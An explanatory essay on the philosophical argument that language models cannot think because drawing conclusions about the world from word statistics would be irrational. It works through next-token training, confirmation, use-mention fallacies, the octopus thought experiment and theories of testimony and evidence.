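# The argument that language models cannot think because inferring facts from word statistics is irrational

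## How language models learn from text, and the terms of the dispute

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, runs on such models. They answer questions, write programs and hold conversations well enough that people readily speak of them as thinking, but philosophers disagree about whether they ever literally think. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, the philosophers Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argued that ChatGPT does not, because it would be irrational if it did and thinkers are by nature rational. To judge this argument, a reader needs to know roughly how a model learns from text and what philosophers mean by a few words, such as "belief" and "evidence", that they use more strictly than other people do.

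### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, transforms the sum and passes it on. Nobody writes grammar or geography into the weights. Training sets them, and the objective of that training, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it, is to learn a probability distribution over sequences of text. The text comes in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any sequence, the network computes a probability for every token that might follow:

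P(next token | all the tokens before it)

Given the words "The capital of Rwanda is", a half-trained model might produce the probabilities in the middle column below. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes for simplicity that "Kigali" is a single token.

| Next token | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Kigali | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| a | 0.08 | 0.06 |
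| located | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Nairobi | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| everything else | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The page in the training data continues with "Kigali". The training program then calculates the loss, which measures how bad the prediction was. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, here −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If the model had given "Kigali" a probability of 1, the loss would have been 0. If the page had continued with "Nairobi", the loss would have been −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

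A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for each weight in the network, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimisation algorithm moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose. At the network's output the slopes are easy to read off. Each token has a score there, from which the network computes its probability, and the slope for the correct token's score is its probability minus 1, so −0.40 for "Kigali". For any other token the slope is just the probability, so +0.05 for "Nairobi". Subtracting these raises the first score and lowers the second. The right-hand column shows the effect of one greatly exaggerated step, after which the loss on this example stands at about 0.34.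 Real steps are tiny, and the cycle repeats over millions or billions of examples. Since the same weights serve every sentence, a step taken on a sentence about Rwanda also shifts, very slightly, what the model predicts about Burundi.

Training compares the model's predictions only with text. The location of Rwanda's government affects this calculation only through what people have written. If most of the pages had named Nairobi, the same procedure would have lowered the loss by raising the probability of "Nairobi". Word statistics are facts about which tokens tend to follow or accompany which others, and much of the dispute is over what conclusions, if any, they support.

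To produce text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The model's weights do not change while a user chats with it. Engineers call this way of producing text "inference", a word philosophers use for a kind of reasoning. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) remark in *How LLMs Might Think* that whether the engineers' inference is also inference in the philosophers' sense is part of the dispute.

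### Pretraining and what comes after

The training described so far is called pretraining, and it uses a large collection of websites, books, articles and computer code. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is poor at conversation. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, illustrated why with a question about Rwanda's neighbours. In ordinary text, that question followed immediately by its answer is not an especially likely sequence of words. A page of dialogue from a play, with speakers' names, is likelier. Developers at the time therefore put a short invented script, hidden from the user, before the user's question. In the script, a knowledgeable machine answered a person correctly, and the model continued the dialogue.

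Later training, or posttraining, makes most such coaxing unnecessary. Developers first train the base model on example prompts paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank the model's outputs, developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that its outputs score higher. Developers may also reward the model for results on tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

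Researchers disagree about how much training on human feedback changes what a language model is. Shanahan held that a model adjusted this way is still a model of how tokens are distributed in human language, only slightly perturbed. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) treats the change as more significant, because raters can reward an answer for being true rather than for being the most likely continuation. Shanahan's description fits a light adjustment well, but it fits less well as the later training gets heavier, because probabilities tuned to earn a reward no longer estimate how any existing body of text continues.

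### Belief and thought

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case. Philosophers who use the word this way don't imply the doubt that "I believe so" often signals in everyday English. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk, and people have very few of them in mind at any moment. The same entry describes Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it to a daughter while they watch a video about molluscs. During those days Kai had a standing belief about snails. When Kai recalled it during the video, it became occurrent, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's term for a belief at the front of someone's mind.

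People believe propositions, which are distinct from the sentences that express them. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can hold the same belief but state it in different words.

Gottlieb and colleagues use "thought" broadly, for occurrent judgements as well as standing beliefs and desires, and they take thinking to involve movement from one thought to another. A thought about the world, in this debate, is a thought about something other than words: that Kigali is hilly, say. (Words are of course part of the world too. The phrase is shorthand.)

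Storing information is not enough for belief. A dictionary contains the meanings of words, and tracks in the snow record which animals passed in the night, but Hofweber and colleagues observe that it would be odd to say the dictionary or the snow knows these things. They propose that beliefs must also be subject to a standard of correctness, so that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who merely imagines it has not. On this view, the internal states of a purely pretrained model are not beliefs even if they represent the world, because their standard of success is capturing the training data, and a false but convenient picture of the world might do that perfectly well. Training that rewards truthfulness could turn such states into beliefs.

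That conclusion depends on using the purpose of the training as the standard, which other accounts of belief don't do. Representationalists hold that a belief requires a suitable internal representation that plays the right part in reasoning and action. Dispositionalists look at the pattern of actual and possible behaviour. If a visitor from space practised tax law and followed football just as a human neighbour might, they would say the visitor had the usual beliefs about tax and football, whatever was in the visitor's head. A chatbot meets the dispositionalist test more easily than the representationalist one, though text captures only a small part of human behaviour. No account of belief is generally accepted, so philosophers often assume for the sake of argument that a model has beliefs and ask what its reasoning would then be like.

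### Inference, evidence and support

An inference is a step from one belief to another that the first is supposed to support. For example, someone who believes that it rained last night might infer that the ground is wet. One thought can also lead to another without supporting it, as when the smell of bread reminds someone of their grandmother.

Evidence is whatever bears on whether a belief is true, as a puddle bears on whether it rained. It can support a conclusion in two ways. Premises entail a conclusion when they cannot all be true and the conclusion false: if Kigali is Rwanda's capital, and every capital is a city, then Kigali is a city. Confirmation is weaker. Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable, given background information, as a wet street usually confirms that it rained. In symbols, evidence E confirms hypothesis H against background K when

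P(H | E and K) > P(H | K)

Suppose the chance of rain on a given night is 0.3. The street is wet in the morning after 90 per cent of rainy nights and 20 per cent of dry ones. Then the probability of rain, given a wet street, is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

and the wet street has confirmed rain. Now change the background. A cleaning lorry hoses the street before dawn, so that it is wet after 90 per cent of dry nights as well. The same sum gives 0.3, exactly where it began, and the wet street confirms nothing. Whether one fact is evidence for another therefore depends on what else the reasoner has to go on. Confirmation also comes in degrees, and evidence that lifts a hypothesis from one chance in a hundred to two has confirmed it without making it reasonable to believe.

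According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang call an inference correct when the premise beliefs entail or confirm the conclusion belief. An inference can therefore be correct even when its conclusion is false, and reaching a true conclusion by luck does not make it correct.

### Rational, irrational and arational

On the same definition, a subject is rational if and only if most of its inferences are correct. Suppose two people live on the street with the lorry and know its rounds. One sees the wet tarmac, remembers the lorry and checks the garden before deciding whether it rained. The other concludes every morning that it rained, and reasons about most things the same way. The first is rational and the second irrational. Hofweber and colleagues use a toaster to illustrate a third category, the arational. A toaster makes no inferences, so the norms of reasoning do not apply to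 it and it cannot fall short of them. An argument that a language model is not rational may mean that it is irrational, like the second person, or arational, like the toaster.

Two other uses of "rational" are common in writing about AI. Some researchers apply the word to any system that does what its designers want. Hofweber and colleagues call this the deflationary sense and instead use one that concerns how a system's internal states produce its behaviour. Within that second sense, they study coherence, for example whether a model holds contradictory beliefs at the same time. The argument about ChatGPT concerns response to evidence, which differs from coherence because a person may hold perfectly consistent beliefs with no evidence for any of them.

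### Words and what they stand for

Compare two sentences:

Kigali is a city.

"Kigali" has six letters.

"Kigali is a city" uses the word "Kigali" to refer to a place, while "'Kigali' has six letters" mentions the word itself, as the inner quotation marks show. One test is to substitute another name for the same place. "The capital of Rwanda is a city" is still true, but "'The capital of Rwanda' has six letters" is false. Philosophers learn this distinction early; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* cites Donald Davidson's memory of the "stern sermon" on the subject that came with his first lessons in logic.

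Word statistics are facts about words that are mentioned, not used. That "Kigali" often follows "The capital of Rwanda is" is a fact about expressions, as is the fact that "Kigali" has six letters. Shanahan argued that knowing "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. He compared this to a nursery rhyme, where one can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing that twinkle twinkle little. The example shows that these are different pieces of knowledge, but it leaves open whether the first could be evidence for the second, as a puddle can be evidence of rain.

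### What is in question

The dispute is over whether language models think about things other than words. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang can accept that a model might make correct inferences about tokens and still deny that it thinks about cities or rain.

The dispute is about whether language models can think, not whether they are conscious. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking doesn't require consciousness, so a model might think without having any experience. Whether a model is useful is also a separate question. An encyclopedia is useful and almost entirely accurate, but Shanahan comments that saying Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi was would be a figure of speech. A system could also think without being useful to anyone.

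The training objective alone does not show how a language model predicts text. A network might do it by memorising phrases or by some more elaborate means. Shanahan came close to arguing that a machine built to predict tokens does nothing more, in saying that a bare model, considered apart from the chatbot around it, does not really know anything because at bottom it only predicts sequences. Millière and Buckner call the general form of this inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the later stages of training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped the eye by favouring animals that left more offspring, but that fact does not explain how an eye forms an image.

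## The argument from rationality, premise by premise

Stoljar and Zhang's argument has two premises. One applies a general claim about thinkers to language models, and the other concerns the evidence such a model would have to reason from. Gottlieb and colleagues set it out in three lines:

R1. If large language models (LLMs) think, then they are rational.

R2. If LLMs think, then they are not rational.

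Therefore, LLMs do not think.

The premises can both be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose a man is expecting a visit from his sister. According to the timetable, if she took the night bus, she arrived before eight. But he waited at the station until eight and she did not appear, so if she took the night bus, she did not arrive before eight. He can believe both statements, and he should conclude that she did not take the night bus.

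The table below covers every possibility for R1 and R2. It treats "if A, then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, as is usual in elementary logic.

| Possibility | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs think and are rational | true | false |
| LLMs think and are not rational | false | true |
| LLMs do not think | true | true |

Both premises are true only in the bottom row, where the conclusion is also true, so the argument is valid. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject R1 or R2.

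Someone who is unsure about the premises can still work out how far they support the conclusion. At least one premise is true in every row, and both are true only in the bottom one, so

P(LLMs do not think) = P(R1) + P(R2) − 1

A person who is 90 per cent sure of R1 and 80 per cent sure of R2 should be 70 per cent sure that LLMs do not think. If they are only 60 per cent sure of each premise, the figure falls to 20 per cent. So a person can think each premise is probably true and still think the conclusion is probably false.

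The argument is valid only if "rational" means the same thing in both premises. It does, because Stoljar and Zhang use it in both to describe a subject whose inferences are mostly correct. If R1 used "rational" in the everyday sense of sane or sensible, and R2 used it in this technical sense, the conclusion would not follow.

### From word statistics to Rwanda

R1 is a thesis about minds, and Stoljar and Zhang note that versions of it appear in several parts of the philosophical literature. The facts about language models come in with R2. As Gottlieb and colleagues report the reasoning, a model's inferences, if it made any, would be incorrect, because its premise beliefs would not support its conclusion beliefs. (Their preprint once attaches this idea to R1, where the sense requires R2.) Spelled out, the case for R2 has four assumptions:

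- If a language model thinks, it makes inferences.
- The premise beliefs in those inferences are always about statistical patterns among tokens.
- The conclusion beliefs are about the world.
- Beliefs about patterns among tokens neither entail nor confirm beliefs about the world.

If all four are true, the model's inferences are incorrect and the model is not rational.

Suppose, then, that a model has this premise belief:

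In the training text, "Kigali" usually follows "the capital of Rwanda is".

From it, the model infers:

Kigali is the capital of Rwanda.

The premise does not entail the conclusion, because what people usually write can be wrong or out of date. Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in 1991. In a collection of pages from the 1980s, "Lagos" would usually follow "the capital of Nigeria is", and a reader who concluded from this that Lagos is the capital today would be mistaken. So if the inference about Kigali is correct, it must be because the premise confirms the conclusion, and Stoljar and Zhang deny that it does.

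Their diagnosis, on Gottlieb and colleagues' account, is that a model reasoning this way would constantly commit use-mention fallacies. A use-mention fallacy treats a fact about an expression as if it were a fact about the thing the expression stands for. Here is a crude one:

"Everest" is shorter than "Kilimanjaro".

Therefore, Everest is shorter than Kilimanjaro.

It is true that "Kilimanjaro" has more letters than "Everest", but the conclusion that Kilimanjaro is taller is false by almost three kilometres. The premise mentions the two names and the conclusion uses them to talk about mountains, and the length of a mountain's name has no bearing on its height. The inference about Kigali also goes from a premise that mentions words to a conclusion that uses them. Its conclusion happens to be true, but that doesn't make the inference a good one. A person could also infer from the lengths of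 the names that Kilimanjaro is taller than Ben Nevis, which is true, but not because its name is longer.

People learn about the world from facts about words. A traveller who finds "Kigali" printed after "Capital:" in an atlas can reasonably conclude that Kigali is the capital, because he also believes that "Kigali" names a particular city and that atlas makers usually get capitals right. His premises are not only about words, so the case for R2 depends on the assumption that a model's premise beliefs are *always* about tokens. If the model also had beliefs about writers and what they know, it could reason as the traveller does.

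The two fallacies also differ in that nobody chose the name "Everest" to match the mountain's height, whereas people write that Kigali is the capital of Rwanda largely because it is. Whether this connection makes word statistics evidence depends on the background information used to assess them.

### Correct inferences about tokens

Suppose the beliefs a model infers are about words, like the beliefs it infers them from. If "Kigali" followed "the capital of Rwanda is" in 710 of the 1,000 places where the phrase occurred, then it will probably follow the phrase the next time. This is ordinary induction, no worse than expecting rain in April because most Aprils have been wet. The premise and the conclusion both mention words, so there is no use-mention fallacy. Stoljar and Zhang concede that a model's conclusions might be about words. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang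 think this does little to help the model, which would then reason correctly only about tokens.

This concession matters more than that response suggests. Gottlieb and colleagues also report that Stoljar and Zhang count inferring as a form of thinking. If it is, a model that made correct inferences about tokens would be thinking, though only about which word comes next, and the title's claim that ChatGPT doesn't think would be false.

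A person can do something similar for a while. In 2015 Nigel Richards, a New Zealander, won the French-language world Scrabble championship without speaking French. He had memorised the words that the rules allowed. He had to think hard about strings of letters, but he did not need to think about what the words meant. If a model makes correct inferences about tokens, it is in the same position as Richards during a game, except that it has nothing else to think about.

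The concession also counts against R2, because Stoljar and Zhang define rationality by what happens in most cases. A 300-token reply might involve 300 next-token predictions but contain only a dozen statements about the world. If every prediction counts as a correct inference and every statement as an incorrect one, the model makes 300 correct inferences out of 312, so it is rational by their definition and R2 is false.

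Stoljar and Zhang can avoid this by leaving inferences about tokens out of the count. The argument then becomes:

If LLMs think about the world, they are rational in their thinking about the world.

If LLMs think about the world, they are not rational in their thinking about the world.

Therefore, LLMs do not think about the world.

This version is also valid, and its conclusion is the one that matters to the dispute. But its first premise is stronger than R1, because a subject can be rational overall and irrational about one topic. Some gamblers believe that black is due after a run of reds at roulette. A gambler could make that mistake about every spin and still reason well about nearly everything else. R1 allows for such a person. But if people thought about a topic only when they were mostly rational about it, the gambler would never think about the next spin, which is absurd.

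A defender can answer that the gambler's mistakes are recognisably about roulette because the gambler knows a good deal about wheels, chips and croupiers, and acts sensibly on most of that knowledge. If Stoljar and Zhang are right about R2, a language model has no such stock of well-founded beliefs about the world beyond words, because all its conclusions about that world rest on premises that fail to support them. This makes the narrower premise defensible, but evidence that thinkers are mostly rational overall is not enough to establish it, so it has to be defended separately.

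### How strong the conclusion is

The article's title says that ChatGPT doesn't think, but a research group that announced the article by Stoljar and Zhang on its website described it as showing why such systems "cannot think". R1 and R2 need only be true to establish that ChatGPT does not think, but they would have to hold in every circumstance in which ChatGPT might exist to establish that it cannot.

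R2 holds less widely because it depends on how developers build and train these systems. Gottlieb and colleagues limit their discussion to models built and trained in roughly the current way. In their account of R2, the premise beliefs concern patterns among English tokens. ChatGPT has accepted images as well as text since 2023, and a model that learned partly from photographs would have different kinds of premises, whether or not they supported its conclusions better.

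The strength of R1 is harder to settle. In their abstract, Stoljar and Zhang write that thinkers are "by their nature rational", which sounds like a claim about what a thinker has to be. Yet Gottlieb and colleagues report that the article presents R1 as a "by-and-large" claim that is neither analytic nor metaphysically necessary. An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean. A metaphysically necessary truth could not have been false. Many philosophers think "water is H2O" is necessary in this sense, even though chemists had to discover it. If R1 is neither analytic nor necessary, then the idea of an irrational thinker is not a contradiction, and such a thinker could exist.

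One reason to weaken the claim is that people often reason badly. Gottlieb and colleagues mention the research on heuristics and biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65, though the number was no evidence about the United Nations. R1 is consistent with results like this, since people who are swayed by an irrelevant number may still get most of their inferences in a day right.

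The two descriptions of R1 are compatible if "by nature" works as it does in biology. Dogs by nature have four legs, and a dog that loses one in an accident is still a dog. Likewise, a thinker could be irrational, but only if something had gone wrong with it, such as an illness or an injury. This reading would count against a language model that reasoned only from word statistics, because the model would be working exactly as its designers intended, and nobody could explain its irrationality as damage to an otherwise rational thinker. But land vertebrates also typically have four legs, and snakes have none even though nothing has gone wrong with them. Language models might similarly be a kind of thinker that is irrational without anything having gone wrong.

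If R1 instead means only that most thinkers are rational, it makes the conclusion probable without proving it. The man at the bus station relied on a claim of this sort, because night buses mostly keep to the timetable but sometimes run late. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that 95 per cent of thinkers are rational, and that someone begins by giving LLMs an even chance of thinking. The possibilities then have these probabilities:

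| Possibility | Before accepting R2 | After accepting R2 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs think and are rational | 0.475 | 0 |
| LLMs think and are not rational | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| LLMs do not think | 0.500 | 0.952 |

Accepting R2 eliminates the top row. Rescaling the other two rows to total 100 per cent, with their ratio unchanged, lowers the chance that LLMs think from 50 per cent to about 5. For someone who started out 90 per cent sure that LLMs think, the same calculation gives 0.045 / 0.145, or about 31 per cent. That is a large drop, but it leaves a real possibility that LLMs think irrationally.

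The figure of 95 per cent is invented, and a real one would be hard to find. The known thinkers are humans and other animals, which have senses and must find food and avoid danger. A generalisation from them may not extend to a network trained on text. Most birds fly, but someone who has seen only sparrows and gulls should be cautious about predicting whether penguins do.

It would therefore be misleading to say that, according to Stoljar and Zhang, language models are "constitutively irrational". A feature is constitutive of something if having it is part of what it is to be that thing, as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. Stoljar and Zhang argue that language models would be irrational if they thought, and use this to conclude that they do not think. Something that does not think cannot reason badly. Nor does the by-and-large version of R1 make rationality constitutive of thinking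 in the strict sense. The label does correctly suggest that the irrationality described in R2 would be systematic, because it would come from the way the model gets its evidence and would affect all its conclusions about the world. It is more accurate to say that a language model would be systematically irrational if it thought at all.

### The octopus test

Stoljar and Zhang end their article by contrasting their argument with a better-known one that people often take to show that ChatGPT doesn't think. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made that argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), which they published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared.

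In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands. They talk to each other using telegraphs and an undersea cable that earlier visitors left behind. A highly intelligent octopus, O, finds the cable and listens in. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then O grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

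A may not notice the deception while exchanging small talk with O. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how well it works. O cannot build the catapult because it doesn't know what objects "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can only send back the sort of praise that B has sent before. Later a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon out of them. O cannot help, and the bear eats A before A can discover the deception.

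Bender and Koller distinguish between form and meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or pulses in a cable. Meaning is the relation between those forms and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. This leaves open whether a system that also learned from pictures or from people's actions could understand language.

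Bender and Koller stipulate that O, the octopus, is highly intelligent, and its predictions about the telegraph signals are excellent inferences from excellent evidence. O can think, but it doesn't understand English. To conclude from the octopus example that ChatGPT doesn't think, one needs a further premise, for instance that a language model, unlike an octopus, has nothing to think with except the language it was supposed to learn.

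The two arguments also object to different things. O never comes to believe that A's catapult throws coconuts, because nothing has connected the word "coconut" to coconuts. Stoljar and Zhang can suppose for the sake of argument that ChatGPT has beliefs about Kigali, but they object that nothing available to ChatGPT would support those beliefs.

Someone could have either problem without the other. Imagine a fluent English speaker who receives a printout showing that "Butare" usually follows "the capital of Rwanda is" in a collection of text. She knows that a program produced the text by filling in place names at random. She understands what it would mean for Butare, a city in southern Rwanda, to be the capital, so Bender and Koller's objection does not apply to her. If she concluded from the printout that Butare is the capital, she would be doing what Stoljar and Zhang describe, drawing a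 conclusion about a city from a fact about words that does not support it. O, by contrast, does not understand the messages but correctly infers which signals will come next.

The arguments also differ in how far chatbots' behaviour can test them. Bender and Koller's argument can be tested to some extent, because they predicted that a system with no access to meaning would reveal that lack in a new enough situation. Chatbots now give sensible advice to someone who has a few sticks to fend off a bear. This does not settle the matter, because the web, unlike the islanders' telegraph messages, is full of advice about bears. A chatbot may be doing what O did with far more material.

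Stoljar and Zhang's argument does not depend on ChatGPT making mistakes. Every answer could be true, and R2 would still hold if the premises behind the answers did not support them. More accurate answers therefore cannot refute R2 directly, but they make it harder to believe, because a system that reached thousands of true conclusions from irrelevant premises would be extraordinarily lucky.

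## Can word statistics be evidence about the world?

ChatGPT's many true answers would be less surprising if its premises were relevant to them. The case for R2 assumes that beliefs about patterns among tokens neither entail nor confirm beliefs about the world. We can assume for now that a model does hold such beliefs as premises, though that is a separate question. The old pages about Lagos show that these beliefs don't entail beliefs about the world, but they might still confirm them. Evidence e confirms a hypothesis h if h is more probable given e and the background information k than given k alone.

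### One text and two texts

Imagine a learner who knows that one of ten cities is the capital of Rwanda but has no idea which, so each has a probability of 0.1. The learner also believes that anyone writing on the subject names the true capital with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine cities. Any particular wrong city then has a probability of 0.2/9, or about 0.022. The learner reads one text, which names Kigali:

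P(Kigali given the text) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2/9) = 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8

The calculation is easier to extend to more texts if it uses odds. A text is 36 times more likely to name Kigali if Kigali is the capital than if some other city is (0.8 divided by 0.022). This figure is called the likelihood ratio. The odds that Kigali is the capital start at 1 to 9, and a text naming Kigali multiplies them by 36, to 4 to 1. A second such text by an independent writer multiplies them by 36 again, to 144 to 1, or a probability of about 0.993.

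Much depends on the word "independent". If the second writer merely copied the first, the second text adds nothing.

| What the learner has read | Likelihood ratio of the latest text | Probability that Kigali is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.100 |
| One text naming Kigali | 36 | 0.800 |
| A second, by an independent writer | 36 | 0.993 |
| A second, by a writer who copies half the time | 1.76 | 0.876 |
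| A second, by a writer who always copies | 1 | 0.800 |

Web pages often copy one another, so a thousand pages naming Kigali are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent reports, but they still give this learner some evidence.

A different learner sees the same texts but lacks the belief about writers, so it has no reason to link strings to facts. As far as it can tell, a page is as likely to contain "Kigali" if the capital is Butare as if the capital is Kigali. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 0.1 however many texts the learner reads.

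The two learners have identical word statistics and differ only in k, so whether word statistics support conclusions about the world depends on what else the learner has to go on. Stoljar and Zhang's claim is right about the learner with no view about writers and wrong about the one who thinks writers usually know what they are writing about. Stoljar and Zhang apply the claim to language models because, as Gottlieb and colleagues report, they think a model's premise beliefs are always about tokens. If so, k would contain nothing about writers. Anyone who thinks the texts support a model's conclusions has to explain how k comes to include more than beliefs about tokens.

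Humans face a version of this problem whenever they believe what others tell them, which philosophers call learning from testimony. David Hume held in 1748 that people trust reports because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that children trust what they hear long before they have checked any of it. He called this inborn tendency the principle of credulity, and thought experience mainly taught people whom to distrust. A learner with nothing but text cannot meet Hume's standard, because it can never compare a report with the fact. Reid's account is more promising for such a learner, if something in how engineers build a network could serve the same function as credulity.

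### Trust as a built-in bias

Every learner needs prior assumptions. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this is true even of learning which strings belong to a language. The blogger jacktlab presents Gold's theorem as a guessing game in *Three limits on understanding language*. One player thinks of a language, meaning a set of permitted strings, and lists its strings one by one. The other must eventually settle on the right language without being told whether any guess is correct.

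Suppose the list so far is "ab", "aab" and "aaab". A player who guesses that these are the only permitted strings, or who always guesses exactly the strings seen so far, will be wrong if the language is infinite. Another player might guess "any number of a's, then a b". If the language contains only those three strings and the list keeps repeating them, that player will never see evidence that the guess is wrong. Gold showed that no strategy works for every language if the candidates include all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. With fewer candidates, a strategy can work. Children do learn languages, so jacktlab concludes that they must have other help, such as brains inclined towards the kinds of language people speak, or the experience of being misunderstood.

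Some patterns are also easier for neural networks to learn than others, because of the networks' architecture and the way training adjusts their weights. Their k is therefore not empty. But a sceptic can point out that these biases are about strings, and may favour one grammar over another without making a string any more likely to match a fact.

Engineers could conceivably build a network with the right bias, which moved directly from "people write that Kigali is the capital" to "Kigali is the capital". The sceptic would then say that a tendency to make an inference does not justify it. Some people seem naturally inclined to think that black is due after a run of reds, and that does not make the belief sensible. But by the same reasoning Reid's trusting child would be irrational, since it has no reason for its trust either, and few people would call a four-year-old irrational for believing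 her mother about the capital of Rwanda.

The sceptic has a stronger argument, which is that the child can check what she is told. She hears that the stove is hot, touches it and finds that it is. She makes such checks repeatedly, so she would begin to notice if her mother told her nonsense. Pretraining includes no such checks. It rewards the network for predicting what people write about stoves, whether or not they are right. Later training that rewards true answers comes closer, since human raters can compare an answer with what they know, but the network still learns only how the raters scored it.

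### What the texts say about themselves

The training text also contains many statements about writing, such as that encyclopaedias are usually accurate, that newspapers print corrections, and that "Kigali" is the name of a city. A learner might try to get its background information from these statements.

If the learner doesn't yet trust texts, it has no more reason to trust a text about texts, just as a stranger's claim to be honest is no reason to trust the stranger. It may also be unable to read that text. Jacktlab takes an example from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which someone finds a letter in Japanese in a bottle. Adding the sentence "This letter is in Japanese", in Japanese, wouldn't help anyone who needed to be told. The blogger uses the name Doug's Law for the general rule that a language alone cannot convey how to interpret that language.

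Agreement between texts is a better source, because a learner can notice it without believing anything the texts say. Suppose the learner thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that writers know the capital, in which case each page names it with probability 0.8, as before. Otherwise, each page names one of the ten cities at random. The learner then reads five pages, and all five name Kigali.

| Hypothesis about writers | Starting probability | Chance of five pages naming Kigali | Product |
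|---|---|---|---|
| They know the capital | 0.01 | 0.0328 | 0.000328 |
| They name cities at random | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.0000099 |

The first product is about 33 times the second, so the learner should now be 97 per cent sure that writers know the capital, and about as sure that the capital is Kigali. To get there, the learner only had to start by accepting that writers might be reliable, without yet trusting any of them.

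The sceptic can reply with another hypothesis, that writers all repeat a name somebody once picked arbitrarily, the way everyone who recites a nursery rhyme uses the same words. If that name was equally likely to be any of the ten, the chance of five pages naming Kigali is 0.1, higher than for writers who know the capital but sometimes slip. If this hypothesis also starts with a probability of 0.01, taken from the random hypothesis, the probability that Kigali is the capital is only about 0.32 after five pages. After ten unanimous pages it drops to 0.19, because writers who were right 80 per cent of the time would probably have disagreed by then. Agreement is evidence that the texts have a common source, but the learner still has to work out whether that source is the fact they seem to report.

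Real text gives a learner more to work with than one repeated name. If hundreds of writers mention the straight-line distances between twenty towns, the figures for all 190 pairs will roughly fit a flat map. Only 37 numbers are needed to fix the towns' relative positions on that map. If the 190 figures were unrelated conventions that writers merely repeated, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for them all to fit, so the learner has good reason to think that something shaped like a map lies behind the text. A sceptic could accept this and still ask what the learner knows about that thing besides its shape.

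### A link that nobody needs to believe in

Externalists about knowledge hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, apply this view to language models. People spent centuries observing, measuring and experimenting, and wrote down what they found. Developers then trained models on that writing. A reliable chain of causes therefore connects the facts to the model's belief-like states, so on an externalist view the model can have knowledge without believing that texts are linked to facts.

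Their argument also draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that evidence is knowledge from which someone successfully infers more knowledge. On this view, evidence doesn't have to come directly from the senses. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Johannes Kepler inferred from Brahe's observations that they move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton inferred the law of gravitation from Kepler's laws. Kepler's laws were evidence for Newton, even though Kepler had inferred them rather than observed them. People can likewise reason from the melting point of lead after they have forgotten where they learned it. Gomes and Shyam suggest that even Bender and Koller's octopus, listening to enough reports from the islands, might come to know about life on land, much as physicists know about quarks from numbers and graphs on a screen.

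These examples show that a thinker can build on secondhand knowledge, but not how a model could get its first knowledge about the world from facts about tokens. Newton understood Kepler's laws as claims about planets. Physicists can read a graph as evidence of quarks because their k includes a theory of how particles affect their detectors. Someone without that theory would learn nothing about quarks from the same graph.

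The sceptic can also accept that reliability is enough for knowledge but deny that it is enough for rationality. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought Norman irrational to hold the belief. An externalist may insist that Norman knows where the President is, but can hardly claim that he responded well to his evidence, since he had none. R2 concerns rationality in this sense, because Stoljar and Zhang say that ChatGPT, if it thinks, does not respond correctly to its evidence.

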